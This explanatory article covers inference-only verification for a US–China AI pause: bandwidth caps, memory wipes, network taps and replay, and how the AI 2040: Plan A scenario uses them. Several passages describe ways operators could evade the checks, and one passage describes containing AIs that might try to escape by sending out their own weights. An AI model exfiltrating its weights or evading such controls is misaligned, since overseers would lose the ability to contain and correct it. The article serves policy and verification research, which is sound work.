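# Inference-only verification in AI scenario planning and future AI agreements

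## What does inference-only verification mean?

Inference-only verification is a proposed way of checking that the chips in an AI data center only run existing AI models and do not train new ones. It is meant for governments that have agreed to limit AI development but do not trust each other to comply, with the United States and China as the usual example. Inspectors would examine the chips, the cables between them and the traffic on those cables, but would not need to know how the operator's models were made. No such agreement exists yet, and the technical checks range from sketches to small prototypes. The idea is prominent now partly because *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, makes it the first stage of a US–China deal.

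### Training and inference

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To answer a question, the computer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through many layers of multiplications with the weights to predict the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. This is inference, which NVIDIA's *What's the Difference Between Deep Learning Training and Inference?* describes as a trained model generating new outputs from new data. Inference does not change the model's weights.

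Training is the computation that sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far off the output was (the "loss"), and works backward through the layers to find how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Together, these numbers are the gradient. The computer then changes each weight $w$ to $w - \eta \, \partial L / \partial w$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. A large training run repeats this for weeks or months. The gradient's size matters for verification. It contains one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the model itself.

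Developers usually pretrain a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. Each attempt is called a rollout. A grader scores the rollouts, and a training step adjusts the model's weights to make successful rollouts more likely.

Reinforcement learning therefore combines inference and training. Generating a rollout is inference, and only the update that follows changes the weights. The two jobs can run on different machines in different places. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* (2026), a company's account of its own experiment, describes a run in which fourteen Apple computers produced the rollouts and sent them over ordinary internet connections to a trainer on an NVIDIA data-center chip. Somebody who inspected only the Apple computers would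 have found only inference, although the purpose of the run was to train a model.

Verification is difficult because training and inference can mostly use the same hardware. Training begins with the same forward pass through the layers as inference, and its backward pass uses the same sort of arithmetic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of powerful AI, points out in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods that most chips that run AI can also train it. An operator's assurance that "I'm only using these chips for inference" therefore needs some independent check. A few companies sell chips specialized for inference. MIRI expects these to be poor at pretraining, if they work for it at all, but thinks a determined state might use them anyway.

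### Racks and the two networks

Training and inference differ much more in the data that has to move between chips than in the computation on each chip. An AI data center consists of racks, cabinets that each hold a group of chips connected by very fast links. A large model does not fit on one chip, so a group of chips has to share it and pass intermediate results back and forth. This happens as much in inference as in training, so heavy traffic inside a rack reveals little about which one is running.

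The rack connects to two networks. The back-end network joins racks to each other and is built for speed. The front-end network carries prompts in and responses out. It also occasionally carries in a file of weights, when the operator loads a different model.

During inference, a rack can hold a complete copy of the model and serve its own users without depending on other racks. In standard training, each rack computes a gradient on its own share of the training data, and all the racks have to combine their gradients before the next step so that every copy of the model stays the same. They repeat this every few seconds.

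Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, put numbers on the difference, taking as their example DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, its gradient comes to about 1.34 terabytes. A rack has to send that much and receive that much at every step, and if a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is above 260 gigabytes per second. For inference they assume that one chip handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second and that a token takes up two bytes. A rack of 72 chips then needs

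$$72 \times 10{,}000 \times 2 \approx 1.4 \text{ million bytes per second.}$$

That is roughly $10^{11}$ bytes per second for training and $10^{6}$ for inference, a ratio of 100,000 to one. The paper describes these estimates as imprecise (the ten-second step is only an order-of-magnitude estimate), but a large gap would remain even with an error of a factor of 100.

They also measured the traffic on a cluster of two servers with two chips each. Training kept about 1 gigabyte per second flowing between the servers, while inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. The ratio is again around 100,000. The close match with the calculation is surely partly luck, since four chips running much smaller models are very different from a modern data center. Both workloads also began with a burst of traffic while the model loaded, so inference does occasionally need to move something as large as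 a model, though not every few seconds.

All of this describes how developers ordinarily train models. Other methods let groups of chips train separately for longer and exchange updates rarely, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard progress on these methods as the main threat to any check that relies on the gap.

### Three claims

In the verification literature, the prover is the party whose data center is inspected, and the verifier is the party that inspects it. The prover might be a company or a state, and the verifier might be a domestic regulator, an international inspectorate or a rival government. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, treats the prover as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier can deter such a prover with a high enough chance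 of catching cheating, even if it cannot make cheating impossible.

What might a prover want to prove? It helps to keep three claims apart:

- **No training:** these chips do not train models.
- **Permitted models only:** these chips run only models on an agreed list.
- **No other chips:** the prover has no AI chips beyond those the verifier knows about.

Inference-only verification addresses "no training" and "permitted models only", but only for chips that the verifier can already monitor. It cannot establish "no other chips".

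Either claim can be true without the other. A data center might do no training and still run a model that its owner stole or secretly trained somewhere else. A meter on the cables would not detect this, because a forbidden model's responses take up about as many bytes as a permitted one's. If the verifier could confirm that every response came from a model on the list, the prover could not deploy a secretly retrained model in that building. But the prover might still use idle chips there to train one, unless the verifier could also account for spare capacity or stop the results from leaving.

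Amodo Design, an engineering firm that builds verification prototypes, likewise lists "only inference" and "a specific model that has passed certain tests" as separate claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), and notes that some tools support several claims while others support only one. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026), Naci Cankaya, who has designed one of the more detailed verification systems, argues that knowing how computing power is split between training and inference is not enough to guard against covert development. This seems right if the worry is which model a rival is running. Evidence about training alone would still be valuable if the worry is that somebody will build a much stronger model than any that exists today.

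When enforced through hardware, "no training" also tends to become "no large training runs." In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) aim to verify only that known chips do no training run above an agreed amount of computation. One of their proposals is to give a group of, for example, 128 chips fast links to each other but only a very slow link to everything else, enough for text but not for gradients. Such a group could still train a small model or slowly adjust a larger one, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in training a frontier model.

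Researchers who design checks for known data centers tend to explicitly set aside the claim that there are "no other chips". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which is about recording a data center's traffic, puts undeclared computing resources "fully outside of the scope of this work". Checking this claim takes other methods, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) discuss several in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, including satellite images, customs records, monitoring of energy use, whistleblowers and inspections of chip factories. These checks can't be left for later, because the claims depend on each other. Since rollouts are inference, a prover with hidden training chips could generate rollouts on its monitored chips without breaking a rule against training on them, then send the results to the hidden chips.

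### What the verifier can do without, and what it must see

The verifier needs no training data, training code or training logs, and the reason is fairly simple. "No training" is a claim about what the chips do from now on. A finished model arrives in the data center as a file of weights. Which texts went into it, which algorithm produced it and how many chips that took make no difference to whether anyone alters the weights afterward. The same holds for "permitted models only". To recognize a permitted model the verifier has to identify the file, and it can do this with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. (The parties must of course decide beforehand which models to permit. They may want to test a model's abilities for that, but they can test a finished model without its training history.)

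Training verification, which would allow some training within agreed limits, demands far more than inference-only verification because it must check the history of the run, and it is also harder to carry out. *If you can't trust then verify* (2026), an explainer of Cankaya's design, contrasts inference with training. Inference has a clear input and output, typically one prompt and one response, so an auditor can pick a single exchange and rerun it. A training run has long stretches of processing between saved states, with every machine exchanging data with the others, and repeating one stretch may occupy the entire data center.

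Leaving training out of the inspection also lets developers comply without exposing many of their trade secrets, which may matter as much as the engineering considerations. Amodo Design says the aim is to let outsiders check a narrow set of claims while the party being checked withholds model weights, training and customer data, evaluation sets and unrelated details of its infrastructure.

Still, the verifier has to see quite a lot, and how much depends on the claim. To check "no training" through limits on traffic, it must know which chips are in the building and how they connect. Scher and Thiergart expect such limits to require physical access and continued monitoring, but not access to code. In the procedure that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried out, the prover has to vouch that the monitoring covers every link between servers and that nobody has tampered with the readings. An unrecorded cable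 would defeat the check. In the weakest version of the procedure, the prover only gives its word, which might be enough between a company and a friendly auditor but would hardly satisfy a rival state.

Verifying "permitted models only" requires evidence about the content of the traffic as well as its volume. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on all the wires that carry information into or out of the data center, to compute hashes of everything that passes. An auditor can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it. The prover cannot substitute a cleaned-up record, because its hash would not match. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a version in which the sampled prompt and the model's weights then go into a sealed environment inside the data center, where the verifier's own computer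 repeats the calculation and sends out only a verdict. The prover's secrets therefore come into contact with the verifier's equipment, even if the secrets of training do not.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal grew out of a more ambitious one. In 2023 Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way for governments to verify compliance with rules on training itself, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model or a ban on certain kinds of training data. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The prover would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the prover would have to produce a matching transcript for each snapshot. Both sides would then check that retraining from the transcript would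 have led to the snapshot, using a procedure meant to keep the contents confidential. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

Shavit presented this as a high-level design with open problems. One obstacle was that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, many without the security features the scheme required.

Work in 2024 added a narrower goal that required less of both the chips and the prover. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit Kulp and colleagues (2024) with the idea of the "Fixed Set", a small group of tightly linked chips that an owner cannot easily connect to more chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart developed this into a way to distinguish inference from training without reading anyone's code. That same year, Wasil and colleagues distinguished detecting unauthorized training from detecting unauthorized data centers,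 which corresponds roughly to the difference between "no training" and "no other chips".

By 2025, a draft treaty included the narrower goal. *Article VII* of the treaty, published on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, would let an international agency restrict the bandwidth between chips "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training". If the agency could not get sufficient assurance by any method, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

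## What role does it play in the AI 2040: Plan A scenario?

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, inference-only verification is a more temporary measure than in the draft treaty. The United States and China halt all new training in 2029 but keep running their existing models. They use inference-only verification to maintain the pause until they agree on how training can resume.

### AI 2027 and its successor

The AI Futures Project is a US nonprofit whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In the story, companies automate AI research in 2027, the automated researchers build better AIs, and superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) arrives within the year. The story has two endings. In one, the race between the US and China runs out of control, and in the other,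 development slows down. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story followed his team's best guess about the years 2027 to 2029.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, came out on July 9, 2026. According to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario (Hamamoto, 2026), Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content, while Dean led the research on verification. The main text is 90 pages long, and more than a dozen supplements give the details.

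Plan A "is primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but the AI Futures Project also forecasts what would follow if governments carried out the plan. Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections of the scenario, gives his own account of the approach in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which the project did not officially endorse. In his account, America makes only good choices, while everybody else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them. So the US president in the story offers China a deal because the project thinks a president should, and China accepts because the project thinks it plausibly would.

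"AI 2040: Plan A" recommends a course that its writers consider unlikely. According to Hamamoto, five of them put the chance of Plan A at between 3 and 15 percent, and they consider a race at nearly full speed the most likely course, at 25 to 50 percent. They recommend the plan because they think it would turn out much better. Lifland estimates that a Plan A begun in early 2029 would have a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want), compared with 25 percent for the race. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the race.

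### What a scenario can and cannot show

AI 2040: Plan A presents its policy proposal as a story because the AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals fail a test it calls "scenario scrutiny". The test is to write down a detailed, plausible course of events in which the proposal succeeds. The group says that anyone who tries this will often find that the proposal is less likely to work than it seemed, or that it has side effects its supporters never acknowledged.

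Writing a scenario is useful for verification mainly because it forces the writers to put the steps in order. A policy paper can recommend a verified pause without further detail, but someone writing a chapter about 2029 has to decide who counts the chips, what happens about the chips nobody can find, and what the data centers do while diplomats are still negotiating. A careful reader can then notice if a step requires something that only a later step provides.

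The monitoring devices work in the scenario because it was written that way, and only tests can show whether real devices would. If anything, the detail makes the plan less likely, since each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. *AI 2040: Plan A* calls the task immensely difficult and compares it to working out how best to fight a third world war, but still considers it worth attempting.

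*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response to the scenario, argues that Plan A contains only half of a deal, because it explains at length how governments would see all use of computing power but gives them no procedures for making decisions. This gap seems especially serious for inspections. If a data center's output doesn't match its records, somebody has to decide whether the operator cheated or a machine malfunctioned, and the two governments will want opposite answers.

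A Semafor column said the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside self-interest. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his team had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped that more politically savvy people would turn the work into a more compelling plan.

### The deal, year by year

In 2027 Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest election issue, and the data centers under construction cost twice the US military budget. A series of shocks convinces the government that it is losing control of events. But its analysts keep warning that if America slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage.

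In 2029 the president therefore proposes that the two countries slow down together, and China agrees. In Hamamoto's account, Beijing has been worrying about unemployment, social disruption and rogue superintelligence, and about what the United States might do to China if it got superintelligence first. Astral Codex Ten adds a more self-interested motive, which is that China is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

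The two governments first have to find the chips, because checks inside data centers can't do this. Major data center owners publicly declare their large purchases, and their suppliers, including chip factories, declare their sales. Analysts from many countries can then compare the two lists, and each government sends inspectors to the other's sites.

The scenario measures chips in "H100-equivalents". *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines this unit as the processing performance of any AI hardware, expressed as a number of NVIDIA H100 chips. The first declarations cover companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year, the count includes every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of around 280 million.

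In the scenario, investigators still cannot trace about 1 percent of chip sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images reveal data centers that account for half of these chips, and the governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who reports the rest. By the end of 2029, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power.

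The chips then go to licensed data centers, which Alexander calls "whitesites". The rival country's auditors may inspect these sites, and other auditors watch the chip factories to make sure new chips go to whitesites too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the data centers must also be very secure against cyberattack to pass inspection. Moving the chips to these sites gives the verifier the physical access that its monitoring devices require.

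**The pause.** All new training stops during that same first year. Companies can keep selling access to their existing models, and each side installs devices in the other's data centers to verify that nobody is training a new one. The scenario relies most on inference-only verification at this stage. By the end of 2029, most other countries have joined the arrangement, which the scenario now calls the Consortium.

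**Verified training.** Research restarts in 2030. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that frontier training data centers would publish what they do, including their models' architecture and training methods. Operators would enter basic facts such as the size of each training run in a public database, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. With the methods public, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The US and China set a ceiling on how capable models may be, and raise it together.

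But data centers that serve customers stay private, so inference-only verification probably continues after training resumes. Outsiders could study the public training sites but not the private ones, and a company that wanted to train something forbidden would naturally try it at a private site. The Consortium would therefore have to keep checking that private sites only run finished models.

The parties also prepare for the deal to fail. They place new data centers where the rival could seize or destroy them, an arrangement the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

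The second pause begins in 2035, when AI systems equal or surpass top human experts in every field and the Consortium stops making them more capable. Researchers, with much help from those systems, spend the next five years learning how to align AI reliably. Until they succeed, safety depends largely on "control", which means keeping AIs where they can't do much harm even if they try. Slow connections also help with this. Astral Codex Ten describes data centers whose links to the outside are so narrow that an AI would need decades to send out its own weights. A cap on outgoing data might therefore restrain both a cheating operator and an AI that tried to escape.

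In 2040, regulators loosen the rules and a careful advance toward superintelligence begins. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

### Which checks would hold the 2029 pause?

Plan A's verification supplement starts from a whitelist of model weights and programs for running them. The parties agree on the list, and the monitored chips may use nothing else. The list has to cover both weights and programs, because if it covered only weights, an operator could run a training program on a permitted model, and if it covered only programs, an operator could use permitted software to run a model it had trained in secret.

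To enforce the whitelist, the plan combines several physical and computational checks:

- **Interconnect limits.** Engineers remove the back-end network, so that racks can no longer easily exchange gradients.
- **Memory wipes.** From time to time the operator erases a rack's memory in a way the verifier can confirm, then reloads it from a store of permitted weights.
- **Network taps.** Devices on the remaining cables record what goes into and out of the racks.
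- **Replay.** A separate computer that the verifier trusts reruns a sample of the recorded work.

The supplement also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the operator prove that it had run the right model without revealing the model, but describes them as too computationally demanding for now.

Each check is meant to cover gaps in the others. Replay can identify the model that is running, which interconnect limits cannot, but only for the sampled outputs. Neither directly addresses what a rack does with spare capacity while it sends out nothing suspicious. An operator might use that capacity to adjust a model gradually, then leak the result through a channel the taps miss. Regular wipes would destroy most of that work before it added up to much. They are a second line of defense that matters most if the other checks turn out to be imperfect.

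Replay also exposes the prover's secrets to the verifier's equipment. Plan A reduces this problem by making most AI research public. But the pause begins in 2029 and the research doesn't become public until 2030, so companies still have secrets to protect when the pause starts.

### Why start with inference-only verification?

*AI 2040* explicitly recommends inference-only verification first and verified training second, as Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. The simplest reason is that a halt to training is easier to check than a training run. Hamamoto describes the scenario's first-year arrangements as "deliberately crude but easy to verify".

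The sequence also suits the negotiations. Two governments can adopt a rule of "no new training" before they agree on much else. Rules for permitted training would have to set limits on the size of a run and the capability of the resulting model, and define what evidence of safety is good enough. In the scenario, nobody knows in 2029 how to tell whether an AI is trustworthy, and the Consortium doesn't settle its principles until the following year. It would also be odd to ask rivals to open their training runs to each other in the first months of a deal, before either had seen the other keep any commitment.

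Allowing inference makes the pause much less disruptive, because companies keep their customers and revenue, and people can go on using existing models. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, says that the verification tools aren't ready, so a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centers down until the tools worked.

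Alexander reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, but in the scenario the president's proposal, the pause and the refitting of data centers all happen in 2029. To meet those dates, engineers would have to start well before any government had agreed to a deal. Otherwise, training would be forbidden for a time with no way to check compliance, and the parties would have to either switch chips off or trust each other, and Plan A is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

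If inference-only verification can hold a pause, it might also hold an indefinite one, which *AI 2040: Plan A* discusses as an alternative called Plan S. But Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the authors' view that people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to hurry somewhat. International agreements tend to break down eventually, a secret project with even a small share of the world's chips would keep advancing, and better chips and algorithms would gradually make dangerous training possible in much smaller facilities. On this view, a pause gives the parties a limited amount of time, which they should use while it lasts.

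### What happens in the versions without verification?

AI 2040: Plan A also sketches what the United States might do instead of Plan A, and verification is important in two of these alternatives. In Plan B, America leads a coalition against China and sabotages its AI program. Other countries ask how they can verify that the US is keeping to its own rules, but they get no satisfying answer because Washington won't consider letting foreign inspectors into American data centers. The conflict escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage.

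In Plan C, the president tries to negotiate with China. In Hamamoto's account, the talks fail because China insists on checking American compliance itself and the US refuses to admit Chinese inspectors. The leading American company then reluctantly pauses on its own, but only briefly. Competitors catch up and AI-driven research resumes. The scenario refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for the rest of the story.

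In *AI 2040*'s account, the slowdown in the earlier scenario begins after negotiators fail to agree on inspections, and its length depends on how many months of its lead the front-runner is willing to give up for safety. Plan A's slowdown lasts for years because neither side has to fear that the other is secretly training on a significant scale. *AI 2040* calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", where Plan D is the full-speed race.

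### What the plan assumes

A deal of this kind needs a great many things to go right. The authors devote one supplement to their assumptions and defend others in separate supplements on secret projects, verification and economics. The scenario and the summary in Astral Codex Ten between them contain at least these:

- Without a deal, companies would fully automate AI research in about 2030.
- The US government recognizes the danger in time and chooses to negotiate.
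- China prefers a deal it can verify to a race it is losing.
- So few companies design and manufacture AI chips that the two governments can control the supply of new ones.
- Investigators can find nearly all existing chips.
- Engineers can have the monitoring equipment ready within one or two years.
- Training a dangerous AI continues to require a large data center for at least another decade or so.
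- A secret project with the leftover chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.
- The deal survives for a decade or two, even if it doesn't survive forever.
- Guards, monitoring and isolation can contain AIs as capable as top human experts, though they could not contain a superintelligence.

Some of these matter more for inference-only verification than others. The date of 2030, for example, could be wrong by several years without affecting the logic of the checks, although an earlier date would leave less time to build them. Kokotajlo himself thinks events will probably move somewhat faster than in the scenario.

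An error in the assumption about large data centers would be much more serious. If a few hundred chips in an undeclared warehouse were enough to train a dangerous model, the agreement would fail even if the devices in the licensed data centers worked perfectly. AI 2040: Plan A accepts this and gives it as one reason the delay shouldn't last much beyond 2040.

The political assumptions are harder to test than the technical ones, and a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that "AI 2040: Plan A" should have stated them more fully. The scenario depends on American leaders believing by 2028 that superintelligence is possible and that AI policy is inseparable from rivalry with China. The reader suspected that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues. He also thought that a government alarmed enough to make the deal in the scenario might simply take over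 the AI companies, and he could not find that possibility among the alternatives presented.

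## Can limits on data transfer and memory keep chips from training?

Interconnect limits and memory wipes are meant to make large training runs too slow to be worth attempting, though they cannot stop a chip from computing a gradient. A cap on data transfer makes it hard for racks to combine their results, and a wipe destroys the results a rack has stored. How well this works depends mostly on how little data racks must exchange during a training run, which nobody knows at frontier scale.

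How much the checks need to slow training depends on how much computing power stays hidden. Plan A allows for about 1 percent of AI computing power remaining hidden. If the checks slowed training on the monitored chips by a factor of 100, those chips could do about as much training as the hidden 1 percent. Slowing them much further would gain little, since hidden chips would then do most of any illegal training. If investigators could cut the hidden share to 0.1 percent, the checks would need to slow training by a factor of 1,000.

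### How the cap works

Engineers first remove the back-end network, the fast links between racks, but this alone may not slow training much. As a very rough estimate, a rack can send 4 terabytes per second over the back-end network and 1 terabyte per second over the front-end network. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, has a gradient of one terabyte. The front-end network could carry that in about a second, while the racks need perhaps ten seconds to compute each training step.

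The second step is therefore to cap the front-end network at a rate that lets tokens through but not gradients. The effect of a cap follows from a simple formula:

$$\text{transfer time} = \frac{\text{update size}}{\text{bandwidth}}$$

With a cap of 10 megabytes per second (MB/s) for each rack, sending the one-terabyte update takes

$$\frac{10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{10^{7} \text{ bytes per second}} = 10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 28 \text{ hours.}$$

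Standard training has to do this at every step, so a step that would take ten seconds takes 28 hours, about 10,000 times longer. Inference is largely unaffected because, by the earlier estimate, a rack of 72 chips needs about 1.4 MB/s for text, well under the cap.

The cap does hinder inference somewhat. When a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Operators sometimes move this cache between racks over the back-end network. Without that network, they would have to rewrite their software to keep each cache inside one rack. Alternatively, the verifier could allow small groups of a few linked racks, with no fast links between groups. Either way, the burden is probably minor, though this estimate doesn't come from measurements of a production system.

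Loading a model is a more obvious problem, because a file of weights is as big as a gradient, and a one-terabyte model would take 28 hours to pass through the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the verifier could tolerate rare bursts, judge total traffic over a longer period, or run a trusted server that checks a file of weights and then passes it to the rack at full speed. The trusted server looks best, since an exception for anything that resembles model loading could also let in newly trained weights.

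### Training methods that communicate rarely

The factor of 10,000 is based on racks exchanging gradients at every step, but they can exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, published by Douillard and colleagues in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, perhaps 100 or 500, without contacting the others. Each group then calculates how much its weights have changed since the last exchange. The groups average these changes, called "pseudo-gradients", use the average to update their copies, and continue training. SparseLoCo also compresses the exchange by sending only the largest changes and storing them at low precision.

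If a rack computes for $H$ steps of $s$ seconds each and then sends an update of $U$ bytes through a cap of $B$ bytes per second, the slowdown is roughly

$$1 + \frac{U}{B \times H \times s}.$$

Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, provides a realistic basis for estimating how much a data-transfer limit would slow training. Its developers pretrained it with SparseLoCo on 20 replicas, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. The updates were 146 times smaller than they would have been at four bytes per weight. With the same compression, an update for a trillion-weight model would be about 27 gigabytes and take about 46 minutes to send at 10 MB/s. Thirty ten-second steps take five minutes, so a rack would spend about 50 minutes on five minutes of training, a slowdown of about 10 times.

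That slowdown is far below 10,000, and well below the factor of 100 that would match a hidden 1 percent. A tighter cap would help, but it can't be tightened much. A cap of 1 MB/s would give a slowdown of about 90 by the same calculation, but a full rack serving text needs slightly more than 1 MB/s.

The estimate of 10 could be wrong by a lot in either direction. Covenant-72B is far smaller than a frontier model, and a frontier data center would need thousands of replicas where Covenant-72B had 20. Replicas that train separately diverge, and averaging thousands of them may waste much of the work. The estimate also leaves out that each rack would have to receive the other racks' updates, which would take far longer than sending one if thousands arrived separately.

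It is also unclear how much the method reduces model quality. Covenant-72B reportedly performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, but its developers did not train the same model in the standard way for comparison. The original SparseLoCo experiments did, at a smaller scale. A model with 2 billion weights, trained on 16 replicas that exchanged compressed updates every 50 steps, predicted text as well as one trained normally. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train over slow links, but 2 billion weights is very small by current standards.

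Developers have had little reason to make training work at 10 MB/s per rack and have put far more effort into training over fast networks, so a state that wanted to cheat might find large improvements quickly. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart listed advances in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification. They expected that an international ban would push violators toward highly distributed runs, and that inspectors might therefore need to monitor data centers with as few as 5,000 chips. So far, though, the largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten.

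### Tests on real hardware

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher, ran the most detailed experiments on interconnect limits. They rented four NVIDIA A100s, an older chip model, from Microsoft's Azure. The chips were in two servers joined by one ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. On each server they installed a small program that reported its traffic every 15 seconds to a database, which raised an alert if the traffic passed a threshold.

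The researchers further trained two existing language models with different internal designs, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and a version of Mixtral with 3.7 billion. Both runs kept 2 to 3 gigabytes per second flowing between the servers. For inference, they generated text, images and short videos, which all stayed below 1 megabyte per second once the model had loaded. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. They also recommend an alert at 2 gigabytes per hour, because total volume is a more reliable signal than momentary speed when the monitor takes a reading only every 15 seconds.

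They then tried DiLoCo, with the servers exchanging data once every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run because each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, thousands of times the usual traffic of text inference.

The DiLoCo run in this test exchanged its updates at whatever speed the link allowed and made no effort to stay under the threshold. The test shows that the monitor detects a careless DiLoCo run, but not how much a hard cap would slow a run designed to work under one. The formula gives a rough idea of the slowdown. At 1 MB/s, a full update for an 8-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight would take almost four and a half hours to send, but compression on the scale of Covenant-72B's would shorten that to a few minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their attempt naive and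 ask for proper adversarial testing.

Their 1 MB/s limit is also specific to their cluster of four chips, which can serve far fewer users than a full rack of 72. They say the mechanism needs only a couple of person-weeks of engineering and no new hardware. But this version is "trivially spoofable" because the prover's own computers take and report the measurements.

A limiter on separate hardware would be harder to bypass. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design has built a prototype that caps the traffic of a single tray, one of the drawers of chips that make up a rack. The prototype uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. In principle, such a card can enforce a limit without relying on the server's software, provided the verifier trusts the card. Sarbakysh and Moskvin see the prototype as further evidence that limits are workable, but they don't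 report the speed at which it capped traffic or how much it reduced inference performance.

### Images, video and other bulky data

A cap of a few megabytes per second works for text, which takes up little data, but AI use increasingly involves images and video, which are much larger.

In the Sarbakysh and Moskvin experiments, images unexpectedly caused more traffic than video. At one request every two seconds, generating images of about a megapixel produced peaks of 700 kilobytes per second, close to the limit. Generating a five-second video took so much computation that the bursts of output came far apart, and the average traffic was lower. This makes video output somewhat less of a concern, at least for clips of this kind, but the question remains open for images. If 72 chips produced images at the same rate per chip as a four-chip cluster, the peaks would reach about 13 megabytes per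 second, and newer chips are much faster than A100s.

Inputs may be the bigger problem. An AI agent that operates a computer has to look at the screen constantly, and a robot's controller may need continuous video. The verifier still needs to cap data in both directions, though the two caps need not be equal. A cap on outgoing data keeps a rack from taking part in training, because the rack would have to send its results out. But a prover that trained on hidden chips with rollouts from its monitored racks would also want to send new weights back to those racks, and a generous allowance for incoming video would make this easy.

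Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a verification startup, works out a data transfer cap that allows for images, for a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips running a model with 6 trillion weights. Such a rack could read at most about 450,000 tokens per second. That comes to 5 or 6 MB/s for text, with generous allowance for encryption and formatting, and roughly 30 to 60 MB/s for images, at 50 to 150 bytes per token. The brief therefore recommends a cap of 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute.

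This limit is more than twelve times looser than 10 MB/s, yet Lucid Computing claims it would slow training much more, by at least 350 times and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. At 350 times, a run that 440 unrestricted racks could finish in three months would take them almost 90 years. But Lucid Computing assumes that the cheater wants to train a different kind of model, with 60 trillion weights, ten times as large as today's biggest. Training needs much more memory than inference because the chips also have to store gradients and other working data. According to the brief, one copy of such a model and its working data would fill the chip memory of at least 36 racks. DiLoCo normally requires each group of linked chips to hold a full copy, so it wouldn't work here without major changes.

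Other methods split a model across slow links, with each rack holding a few layers and passing its results to the next. Lucid Computing adds a router to counter these methods. The router sends each incoming request to a random rack out of at least 100, so a message meant for a particular rack would have at most a 1 percent chance of reaching it.

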